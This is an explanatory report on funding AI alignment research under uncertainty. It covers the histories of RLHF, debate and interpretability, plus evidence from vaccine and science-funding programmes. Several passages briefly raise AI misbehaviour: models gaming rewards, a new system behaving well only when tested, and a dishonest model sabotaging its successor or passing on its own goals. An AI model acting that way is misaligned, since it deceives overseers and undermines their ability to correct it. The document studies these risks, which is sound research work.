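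This assumption could fail in two ways. If progress within the paradigm stalls, much of the plan's research becomes less relevant, but so does the danger it addresses. If a new paradigm takes over, the danger remains but many of the plans no longer fit, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to rethink their approach from the beginning.

The continuity assumption rules out large jumps in general ability relative to the computing power and research effort that developers put in, but it allows large jumps over a short period. If automated researchers did five years of work in a month, AI could improve enormously in that month without breaking the assumption. The plan therefore allows for an abrupt takeoff, and relies on AI to speed up safety research as well.

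Shah and colleagues base this assumption partly on a search of the history of technology, which found few large jumps, and on scores from broad tests of AI, which have risen fairly predictably with computing power. If the assumption is wrong, tests on one generation of models would give little warning about the next, and the researchers would have no good reason to leave the dangers of superintelligence for later. They accept that a large enough change of paradigm could make the historical evidence irrelevant, so both assumptions might fail at once.

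Google DeepMind's plan favours measures that a developer could add to today's systems at short notice, because highly capable AI might arrive by 2030. If it arrives decades later, the company will have missed the chance to do slower research instead. Shah and colleagues leave agent theory, the science of deep learning and formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) out of the plan, but recommend investing in them. A funder can therefore accept all of Google DeepMind's assumptions and still support some theoretical research.

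Shah and colleagues' plan set aside the risk that an AI's goals might drift as it learns new concepts during use, partly because models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples, which the ARC-AGI puzzles test. They advised developers to watch for this to change. That reason has already weakened. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles. The risk should now be reconsidered, although high scores on puzzles don't show that goals will drift and may partly reflect training on similar puzzles.

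### Surprises that nobody has described

To use an allocation formula, a funder needs a probability for each scenario and some idea of what research would achieve in it. A funder can at least guess both for an abrupt takeoff. For scenarios nobody has imagined, it can only give "something else" a probability of, say, 10%, which doesn't help it choose a project.

Forecasters also allow for problems they may have overlooked. Lifland moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. Halstead assumes a 25% chance that some overlooked bottleneck would make a takeoff last at least six months. The group had earlier overlooked one such bottleneck, the time needed to train new models.

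Forecasters' past record suggests that such allowances should be large. Shah and colleagues and Sarma and colleagues both cite a study of 95 predictions about AI made before 2015, which found that experts contradicted each other and that their forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. Experts still disagreed widely in a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe. A quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. In surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Such a large change in one year suggests that recent progress had surprised many of them.

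*AI 2027* appears to have erred in the other direction. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by the same team, estimates that progress has run at 70–90% of the speed *AI 2027* predicted. The biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the team used to measure it. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and the team saw no sign that it had.

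Most of these errors concern how fast AI would advance along the expected path or how people would react. They are weaker evidence of how often AI takes a different path altogether, which the shift from AlphaGo to language models illustrates better. A funder could reasonably conclude that forecast dates need wide margins, but can't work out from this record how much to spend on scenarios nobody has imagined.

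A funder can pay for things that would be useful in many different futures. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, continuous tracking of what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. In their judgement, these would keep their value whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different paradigm, because skills and institutions don't depend on one technical design. They admit that many of them would not be ready in time if transformative AI came very soon.

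An alignment funder could apply the same idea by supporting researchers with broad training, letting them change topics without reapplying, and keeping some money in reserve. Flexible staff are more useful when a surprise unfolds quickly, because an existing team can change direction in days, while a funder may need months to turn cash into research. Reserves are more useful when it unfolds slowly enough to hire people with the skills it requires.

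Both also depend on somebody deciding that the surprise has arrived. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing warning signs in advance, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They caution that AI has passed many striking milestones without a large change in policy, so they would use the signs to prompt a review rather than an automatic response. Those two signs would reveal a takeoff but could miss a paradigm change. To catch one, a funder might also watch for a system that learns without large amounts of human text and begins to match language models at general tasks, even if it is too expensive or unreliable to sell.

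## Past research that met a surprise

Alignment researchers have already seen one large change in the kind of AI they were preparing for. In 2017 the best-known systems were programs such as AlphaGo that had learned to play games, and language programs could barely hold a conversation. By 2023 language models dominated the AI industry and alignment research. This change is the most direct test so far of how well alignment research transfers to a different kind of AI.

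### The field in 2017

In the 2017 article that advised the field to hedge, Krakovna also sorted research groups by how closely they expected future AI to resemble the AI of the time. Groups that expected a close resemblance ran experiments on existing systems, while the others worked from first principles or looked for alternative designs that would be safe. Krakovna placed safety researchers in industry nearer the first group and those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) nearer the second. MIRI, a nonprofit, studied the mathematics of goal-directed agents.

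The people who expected general AI to resemble existing AI were about half right. Krakovna's example was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A general AI that worked this way would find ever cleverer ways to game its reward. Large neural networks remained the basis of the most capable AI, but the decisive step was training them to predict text. Reinforcement learning became a way to refine the resulting models.

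Krakovna also listed assumptions that few people were exploring, though text prediction was not among them. Evolution strategies, a less popular way to train agents, never became central. But modular AI, in which some parts of a system check others, looks more useful now that developers use separate models to monitor their main ones.

### Learning from human preferences

The research that carried over best began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily specify in code. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. One neural network learned to predict these choices by scoring each moment of a clip, and another learned to behave in ways that scored highly.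 If R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> are the total scores of two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>R<sub>2</sub></sup>)

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance and a lead of two points means 88%. Between 15 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks, and the backflip took about an hour.

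Because this formula doesn't depend on robots or games, researchers were able to use roughly the same method for chatbots, replacing the two clips with two answers.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalled expecting language to matter and planning a version of RLHF for language models in 2017. A prototype from the middle of that year, which used an older kind of network than the transformer, didn't look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI at about the same time, was even more convinced that language was the most important area to study. His team finished its first project on training language models with human feedback in 2019. Christiano's schedule had been about 2.5 times too optimistic.

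This work was a bet on one particular future, and Christiano's reasons for it had little to do with preparing for surprises. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it on those judgements. Most researchers he talked to thought this would take too much human time. He wanted to show that it was practical, so that people would start working on the deeper ways it might fail.

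The method's success also made some other alignment research less useful. According to Christiano, much of the older work addressed problems that human feedback already solves, and would have been needed only if feedback had been too expensive. A project can therefore become obsolete because a simpler method works, even if its assumptions about AI were correct.

Learning from human feedback became so useful that Astral Codex Ten lists it, along with the transformer, among the landmark discoveries that led to modern language models. People who worry about the speed of AI development see that usefulness as a drawback. A commenter on Christiano's essay attributed most of ChatGPT's success to the method, and compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well,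 and that people would soon have noticed how good language models were anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The disagreement matters for judging how well alignment research transfers, because methods that work on many kinds of AI are likely to be commercially useful too.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, designed a method for AI systems that didn't yet exist. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. In one example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can decide the debate based on this last point, without studying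 every fact about both places.

The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues supported the method with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. A judge limited to polynomial time, which grows fairly slowly with the length of the question, can check the answers to problems in the class NP. If two debaters argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class.

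Irving and colleagues wanted the debates to take place in ordinary language, but the dialogue programs of 2018 weren't good enough. They tested the idea on handwritten digits instead. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could see only six of them, and debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the result promising but asked whether lying would still be harder when the facts were difficult to check, and whether people could judge fairly if the debaters were more persuasive than they were.

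Language models later made it possible to study both, and the results are mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argued most persuasively for positions they already held, which gives some support to the idea that lying is harder. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half the judges started with a false general belief, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters. For comparison, some judges talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong.

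| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The two AI judges in the table hadn't been given false beliefs, so their scores aren't directly comparable with people's. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could also be due to chance.

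Debate also may not need its original structure. On coding and logic tasks, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique supplied most of the benefit. Debate also has one encouraging result as a way to train AI. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which it reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary feedback from an AI.

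A funder who supported debate in 2018 had to wait several years for a proper test, and debate still isn't a finished safety method. But the idea stayed viable during that time because it required only that future AI be able to make statements a person could judge.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches somebody act and works out what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game between a person and a robot. Both earn rewards for satisfying the person's goals, but the robot doesn't know those goals at first. The best strategies therefore include the person teaching and the robot actively learning, as well as watching.

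Researchers applied a simplified version of this game to language models. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case in which a person can only state preferences. Progress on the full game was much slower. For years, researchers tried it mostly on small grids with about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AssistanceZero* that progress was slow because planning well while unsure of the goal takes enormous computation, and because the robot needs an accurate model of how people behave.

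Laidlaw and colleagues' system helps a player build houses in the computer game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible designs. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158, and the pair completed about 80% of the house, up from 71% when the player worked alone. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models this way instead of with human feedback. Ordinary feedback gives a chatbot little reason to ask what a user means, but an assistant that is unsure of the goal has good reason to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, connects the older field with current training methods.

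Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes very little about how the robot works inside, so its theory still held when language models arrived. It fell behind the simpler method because that method was much easier to run at scale. A funder can't predict whether research will transfer to a new kind of AI just by checking that the theory is general enough to cover it.

### Interpretability and agent foundations

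Krakovna's article doesn't discuss interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, although it is now one of the field's main areas. In 2017, much of this research was about networks that classify images. Researchers adjusted an image's pixels little by little until a chosen neuron responded strongly, which showed whether the neuron detected, for example, a curve or a dog's head. This technique carried over poorly to language because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps.

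The broader approach of dividing a network into parts and testing how they work together carried over better. By 2021, researchers at Anthropic were using it on small transformers. Many neurons in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated subjects, so researchers later developed sparse autoencoders, extra networks that separate a model's activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Researchers had to replace some tools but kept their questions and much of their expertise, because both kinds of AI were neural networks.

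Agent foundations, MIRI's main subject, depended least on any particular AI design. Its researchers asked how an ideal agent should reason about itself, or what would make an agent accept correction. Krakovna called MIRI's work somewhat controversial but worth having, because no other group relied on the same assumptions. Some of its concepts have lasted, such as "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it), but developers make little use of its theorems when they train or test language models. In 2024 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication and stopped supporting its agent foundations team. Others continue the work, including researchers at the theory network that Tallinn funded.

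Much of this research was about AI far more capable than people, and the theory might still prove useful for such systems, so it would be too harsh to call the research a failure. But a funder who paid for it in 2017 to prepare for unfamiliar kinds of AI got little help with the one that came next. Dedicated work protects against the surprise it was designed for and may not help at all with a different one.

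None of these five areas succeeded because researchers planned for a surprise. Preference learning, debate and interpretability relied only on general features of future AI, such as outputs a person could compare or a network a researcher could inspect, and people could try simple versions on the systems they had. This is mild evidence for funding general methods that researchers can test early, rather than theory they can't test until a particular machine exists. But the evidence comes from a change after which AI still used neural networks, and a deeper change could leave less in common between old and new systems.

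### Whether today's research would survive another change

Some researchers argued in 2026 that much alignment work on language models would remain useful if a different kind of AI replaced those models, partly because developers could apply the work directly. Black-box evaluations are the simplest example, and the software that automates them or searches training data for problems should carry over too.

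Many experiments would also be easy to repeat. For example, one team can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask another team to find it. Researchers could run the same exercise on a new kind of AI, as long as they could train it to do specific things. They could also give it tasks that reward cheating and watch how the cheating spreads to other behaviour. The original findings might not hold, but researchers would already know which questions to ask.

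The argument is more speculative for interpretability. Researchers use sparse methods to find the few parts of a network that are active at any moment. A general AI shouldn't need all its knowledge for every task, so only a few of its parts may be active at once too, and researchers could study those. If different systems learn similar internal descriptions of the world, researchers might even be able to translate a new system's activity into concepts they know from language models.

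The rest of the case is indirect. Language models will probably help design whatever replaces them, and a dishonest model could sabotage that work or give its successor its own goals. A trustworthy model could monitor the new system and help people study it. Hybrid systems that combine language models with something new may also be in use for a long time, which would make the change less sudden.

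Supporters of this argument accept several limits. Work on written reasoning would transfer badly, and familiar tests might no longer predict behaviour. A new system might also be better at noticing tests and behaving well only during them. The argument also leaves out opportunity cost. Even if research on language models could transfer well, the next dollar might be better spent on research into their possible successors.

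In the earlier two-scenario example, dedicated work loses its advantage once about a ninth of main-line work transfers, which is a low threshold. But even if researchers can repeat an experiment on a new system, they may not have a result ready to use. Suppose a test took ten months to develop for language models, and adapting it to a new system takes two. The earlier work saves eight months, but only if people have two months to adapt the test. The next project may also add less than the average one. Once ten good tests for deception are available, an eleventh may be as redundant for the new system as it is for language models.

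Byrnes doubts there would be enough time. He thinks a single training run might take the next kind of AI from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, possibly within a week. The argument for direct transfer assumes a system at least as powerful as current language models but not vastly superhuman, and in Byrnes's fastest scenario the AI would spend almost no time at that stage. Byrnes also expects the new AI to keep learning after its developers have tested it. It could lack a dangerous ability when tested on Monday and learn it by Friday, so even a test that transferred perfectly would falsely reassure the developers.

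Byrnes is equally pessimistic about using AI to align its successors. He expects that by the time the new kind of AI can do useful alignment research, inventing superintelligence will be much easier for it. He expects language models to remain productivity tools, like search engines or programming software. That may underestimate them. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts at research judgement, though on tasks with checkable answers. Anticipating how an unknown system will fail is a different skill, and Byrnes could still be right that alignment depends on it.

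*My AGI safety research* (2025) sets out what Byrnes would do instead. Because nobody knows what form general AI will take, he wants different researchers to prepare for different possibilities. He considers brain-like AI far more neglected than language models. He imagines its developers one day reaching the part of their code that defines the system's rewards and not knowing what to write, and he wants them to find a published answer.

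Byrnes doesn't yet have a plan for aligning brain-like AI. He describes two kinds, one that shapes what the AI wants directly and another that gives it something like human social instincts, and thinks both have severe problems. He compares his work in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud, and found it much harder than the neuroscience he had been doing in 2024. Neuroscientists have plenty of experimental data and know that an answer exists, while someone trying to align brain-like AI has neither. For a funder, this slow progress is evidence that the chance of success is low, but it doesn't help much in judging whether enough people are trying.

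Byrnes also thinks brain-like AI will have somewhat more in common with the game-playing agents of the 2010s than with language models. If so, 2017 research on how such agents game their rewards could become relevant again. Old research is cheap to preserve, and funding a few people who still understand it might be a cheaper hedge than starting a new programme.

### Whether breakthroughs need incremental work

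Main-line research may also lead to breakthroughs nobody planned, which is another reason to support it. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, asked how far major advances in alignment research depend on small improvements. If small improvements contribute nothing and everyone can recognise potential breakthroughs at the start, funders should pay for the long shots directly. If most breakthroughs come from attempts at small improvements that turn up something deeper, the barbell funder's distinction between dependable work and long shots doesn't hold.

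History has examples of both. Engineers spent a century improving steam engines before Sadi Carnot studied how they turned heat into work and helped found thermodynamics. In medicine, by contrast, more than eighty years passed between Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine and Louis Pasteur's first vaccine. Further progress needed germ theory, which came largely from the study of microbes. Gao also considered the possibility that small improvements mainly reassure cautious funders who won't pay for years of work without results. In that case, patient funders could save researchers the time they spend on those improvements.

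The history of preference learning fits the view that breakthroughs grow out of small steps. Christiano and colleagues used the same basic approach that earlier researchers had tried on much simpler tasks. They mainly added scale, and a few years later the method was part of nearly every chatbot. The example doesn't apply to problems that can't be studied through experiments on current AI, and Byrnes believes he is working on one.

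### Coronavirus vaccines before and after 2020

Vaccine research before Covid-19 is probably the best-known case of early work that proved useful in an emergency. It combined two lines of research that scientists had pursued for different reasons.

The coronavirus SARS spread in 2002 and 2003, and MERS, a deadlier relative, appeared in 2012. Both viruses enter cells with a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. In 2017, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several universities reported that two small changes to the MERS spike would hold it in that shape. They had learned the general idea from work on RSV, an unrelated virus that causes serious illness in infants. Much of the money came from the NIH, which wanted vaccines for dangerous viruses that companies had little commercial reason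 to work on.

The other line of research, on messenger RNA (mRNA), was much more general. mRNA carries instructions for making a protein, so in principle a company can switch to a new vaccine by changing the instructions. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed that a chemical change to mRNA prevented much of the inflammation it usually causes. Later money came from people with different aims. BioNTech worked mainly on cancer treatments. DARPA, the US military's research agency, awarded Moderna up to $25 million in 2013 because it wanted faster ways to protect people against new diseases.

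When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, NIH and Moderna researchers settled on a vaccine design within days. They gave the first trial dose on 16 March, about two months later. After the SARS genome became available in 2003, the NIH took about 20 months to start human trials of a vaccine. American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, after trials in which each prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases.

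Earlier research was only one reason for the speed. Governments paid for work to proceed in parallel, infections were common enough for trials to finish quickly, and the virus turned out to be a fairly easy target. The vaccine from CureVac, a German company, provides a rough comparison. It used the same two changes to the spike but not the chemical change to mRNA, and prevented only about 48% of cases. The missing chemical change may not explain the whole difference, since CureVac also used a low dose and tested its vaccine against newer variants.

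The US government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent more than $10 billion and backed six main candidates. Two used mRNA, two used harmless viruses that carry a gene for the coronavirus's spike protein, and two used purified protein. The government paid several companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer declined money for development but accepted a $1.95 billion order for its first 100 million doses, payable on delivery.

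This was a good use of diversification, since a second technology could succeed if the first failed. If each of six candidates had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work was about 95%. The programme made a few enormous commitments to candidates with reasonable prospects, so it was not much like a barbell, and large trials could show within months which candidates worked. Alignment funders could also back rival methods during an abrupt takeoff, but they would have no comparable trial to help them choose which to keep.

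The Covid case is also weaker evidence for preparing against unimagined dangers than it may seem, because two coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks. Scientists didn't know when the next one would appear, but the dedicated research was on a family of viruses they could study, and the mRNA research had many other possible uses. An alignment funder could look for the same combination, such as theory about one plausible kind of AI and methods that would work on many kinds.

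### Preparation that nobody used

Other research prepared for emergencies that ended early or never came. Several teams worked on SARS vaccines, but the outbreak ended before they could test whether the vaccines prevented the disease. A group in Texas led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi had manufactured a SARS vaccine by 2016 but couldn't raise the money for human trials. The group later used what it had learned to develop a Covid-19 vaccine, which India authorised in December 2021, though anyone judging the project in 2019 might have called it a waste.

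Preparation can also do harm. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and for every 100,000 people vaccinated, about one additional person developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

People who look for lessons about preparedness usually start with an emergency and trace the useful research backwards, which guarantees that they find a success. Suppose a government funds 50 projects at $10 million each, each for a different threat. If each threat has a 4% chance of occurring, and each project has a 50% chance of working if its threat occurs, one project succeeds on average. A historian who studies only that project will find that $10 million prevented a disaster and miss that the government spent $500 million on the whole policy.

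A famous success also provides little information about how often such research succeeds. If 200 dedicated projects each have a 2% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one will succeed. If each has a 0.2% chance, there is still a 33% chance. So the existence of one success favours the higher rate by only about three to one, although each success would cost ten times as much at the lower rate.

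Preparation can be worthwhile even if it is never used, just as a fire extinguisher can be a good purchase even if the house never burns down. The 50 projects would be worth their cost if one of them prevented more than $500 million of damage, and Covid-19 vaccines were worth far more than that. With benefits that large, even a very low success rate could justify the spending, provided the failures did little harm.

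The alignment agendas from 2017 are subject to the same bias, because people still talk about them. Krakovna's map is a better starting point than a list drawn up today, since it predates the success of language models, but it covers only research that was prominent enough to include. In a fairer test, independent researchers would review every alignment grant from 2017, including those nobody remembers, and judge how much of the resulting work is useful now. They could also estimate what else the grantees might have done with their time, which the transfer argument leaves out.

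## Studies of research funders that took more risk

Economists have run a version of this test in other sciences. They compare everyone a funder supported in certain years, including those whose work led nowhere, with similar scientists who had a different kind of funding.

The best-known study compares two ways of funding American biomedical researchers. The NIH usually funds a defined project for three to five years, and a scientist whose early results disappoint will struggle to renew the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, chooses people instead of projects. At the time of the study, it appointed them for five-year terms, let them change direction freely and was lenient at the first renewal. Scientists who lost their appointments received two years of reduced support.

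*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s and a comparison group of 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who worked under the NIH's rules. The study weighted the prize winners to resemble the Hughes investigators before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed.

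| Outcome | Hughes investigators compared with prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 96% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work | 35% more |

The extra flops are some evidence that the institute did more than pick better scientists, who should have had more hits and fewer flops. But flops rose about as fast as total output, so on these figures a typical Hughes paper was about 40% more likely to be a hit and no more likely to be a flop. Greater risk-taking should have made both more likely, so it is harder to rule out that the institute chose people who were about to do their best work. Weighting can correct for past papers and citations, but not for promise that only the selection committee noticed. Hughes investigators also had generous funding, so freedom may not explain the whole difference.

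Even if it does, the study is weak evidence for a barbell strategy, because the institute took risks by making a few large, long commitments to scientists who were already outstanding. That is nearly the opposite of giving many small grants to untested ideas.

### Novel work and slow recognition

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, looked for the same pattern in 1,056,936 research articles from 2001. They counted an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and as more novel if the pair was unlikely. They called the top 1% in each field highly novel. Novel articles made up 11% of the sample, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Bias against Novelty in Science*.

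Wang and colleagues reported that a highly novel article had 40% higher odds than an ordinary one of becoming a big hit, meaning one of the most cited 1% in its field. It also had 26% higher odds of being cited by other big hits. If an ordinary article has a 1% chance of becoming a hit, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.4%, so a funder who backed a thousand highly novel articles instead of a thousand ordinary ones would gain about four hits. Citations also varied more among novel articles, so the payoff looks convex, but much less so than in Taleb's picture, where one trial in a thousand supplies half of all the gains. Citations may understate the difference, since they don't measure how much good a discovery does.

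The hits also take time to appear. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, the same researchers reported that, based on fewer than three years of citations, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be top cited. Highly novel papers were ahead from the fourth year, and their lead grew after that. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to pull ahead. The extra citations came from outside the paper's own field. Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles.

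A funder who judges two-year grants by early citations or by the journals where the work appears will therefore tend to drop some of the best novel work. This counts against the short commitments Taleb recommends, at least when citations are the only feedback. Alignment researchers often post their work online and read each other's promptly, so recognition may come sooner. But most of them work on language models and have little reason yet to use research on a kind of AI that doesn't exist.

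### A funder that asked for risky research

The European Commission set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund "high-risk/high-gain" research. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025) examined whether the ERC had done so, using the novelty of applicants' earlier publications as an indicator of how much risk they took.

Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022) quotes the main results from an earlier version of the study. Applicants with a history of risky research were less likely than others to win a grant, especially if they were early in their careers. This was true even of applicants whose past work included big successes, so the panels were not simply avoiding people whose risks had failed.

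The researchers then compared how winners and losers changed after the decision. They found no significant sign that a long, generous grant made senior scientists take more risks. Early-career winners became more likely to do risky research, but only compared with applicants who had reached the second stage and lost. Rejection might have made those applicants more cautious, in which case the grant would explain less of the difference than it seems to.

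This complicates the lesson from the Hughes investigators. Both funders offered long support, yet only one group clearly became more adventurous. ERC applicants have to persuade a panel with a written project, and those who succeed may simply carry out that project. Overwork may also affect the selection. According to the news outlet Science|Business, the researchers concluded that panels took shortcuts because they had so many proposals, and hurried panels could easily fall back on familiar signs of quality.

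The novelty of a scientist's past papers is an imperfect guide to a new proposal, since someone with a conventional record can suggest something bold. Still, Veugelers and colleagues disclosed that Veugelers sat on the ERC's Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018, so the study is hard to dismiss as an outsider's complaint. An alignment funder that says it wants long shots but uses an ordinary review panel could end up making the same cautious grants as before.

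### How well reviewers predict success

The barbell depends on winners being hard to pick in advance. Most of the evidence on whether reviewers can pick them comes from the NIH. Li and Agha (2015) studied nearly 30 years of its grants. Among funded proposals, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). These gaps remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' records and institutions. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, describe two studies that found scores less predictive. Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the same grants and found that scores predicted results only among the top-rated proposals. Lauer and colleagues (2015) found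 no relationship between scores and results at one NIH institute after controlling for grant size.

Even on Li and Agha's figures, reviewers' scores predict only modest differences in results. If one group of grants produces ten high-impact papers, a group with scores one standard deviation worse produces about eight. But the data cover only funded proposals. Reviewers may be good at rejecting hopeless proposals and poor at ranking sound ones, but testing the first skill would require knowing what the rejected applicants would have achieved with funding. Funders could reasonably use reviewers to remove the weakest proposals and then divide the money fairly evenly among the rest.

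Reviewers also share biases. The National Academies describe a randomised study in which Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Some researchers want funders to use more reviewers for each proposal, which would average out chance disagreements but wouldn't correct a dislike of novelty that most reviewers share.

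The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), first funded in 2009, was meant to back energy technologies too risky for companies. Outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 5, but a program director, usually a scientist or engineer on a three-year appointment, recommends which ones to fund. Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. Among the projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would have been rejected if directors had followed the average scores.

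Directors gave more weight to the reviewers' highest score for a proposal than to the lowest. An extra point on the highest score raised the chance of selection by about 16 percentage points, while an extra point on the lowest made no clear difference. So a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 tended to do better than one with three 3s, even though both average 3. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even when the scores were the same.

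The finished projects give an early indication of whether this worked. There were 165 of them, with $393 million of funding.

| Early outcome | All projects | Projects with low average scores compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 percentage points lower |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher |
| Market interest, such as private investment or a new company | 32% | 3.1 points higher |
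| All three | 8% | 1.6 points lower |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Goldstein and Kearney concluded that the directors' choices did not significantly worsen short-term results. But the sample is too small to establish that the two groups are equal. For patents, the data are consistent with anything from a 20-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. Projects with an unusually low minimum score were also 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, so a harsh reviewer may sometimes spot a real problem, although this result could be a fluke because it was one of 15 comparisons.

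Nobody can observe what became of the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, and the outcome that matters most can't be observed yet. The National Academies suggest that projects chosen against the scores might do equally well on average but include more big winners and more complete failures. If so, comparing averages would miss the extra big winners that a barbell funder wants. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* describes a separate, somewhat encouraging study, which found that start-ups with ARPA-E money patented at about twice the rate of other clean-energy start-ups after their awards. Patents are again an early measure, and ARPA-E may have picked start-ups that would have patented more anyway.

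### Stopping and extending projects

ARPA-E can also end projects early. Every quarter, a director rates each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed targets but can recover, and red if it has missed major targets and may not recover. The director can then change the targets, extend the work, cut the budget or end the project.

Directors rarely stop projects early. About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, but ARPA-E stopped only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. On average, a project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its duration by half a year. If each of the 25 stopped halfway through an average award of $2.3 million, the agency would have saved about $29 million, less than 3% of the cost of 440 average awards. In the earlier example of a pilot, nearly all the benefit came from abandoning 95% of projects before the main expense. ARPA-E stops far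 too few projects to save on that scale, though the threat of stopping may make teams work harder or report problems sooner.

The ratings help explain the directors' patience. Of the projects rated red in one quarter, 66% were red again in the next, 29% were yellow and 5% were green. If those odds held every quarter, about four in five red projects would improve at least once within a year. A rule that ended every project at its first red rating would therefore end many that were about to recover. The figures probably overstate how often red projects recover, because they leave out the projects that directors ended. Directors can also lower a target that turns out to be too ambitious, so some recoveries may be due more to easier targets than to better research.

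*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that directors responded more strongly to bad performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. This suggests directors can recognise a struggling project. The study doesn't show what those projects would have achieved with their full budgets, or whether the money they lost was better used elsewhere.

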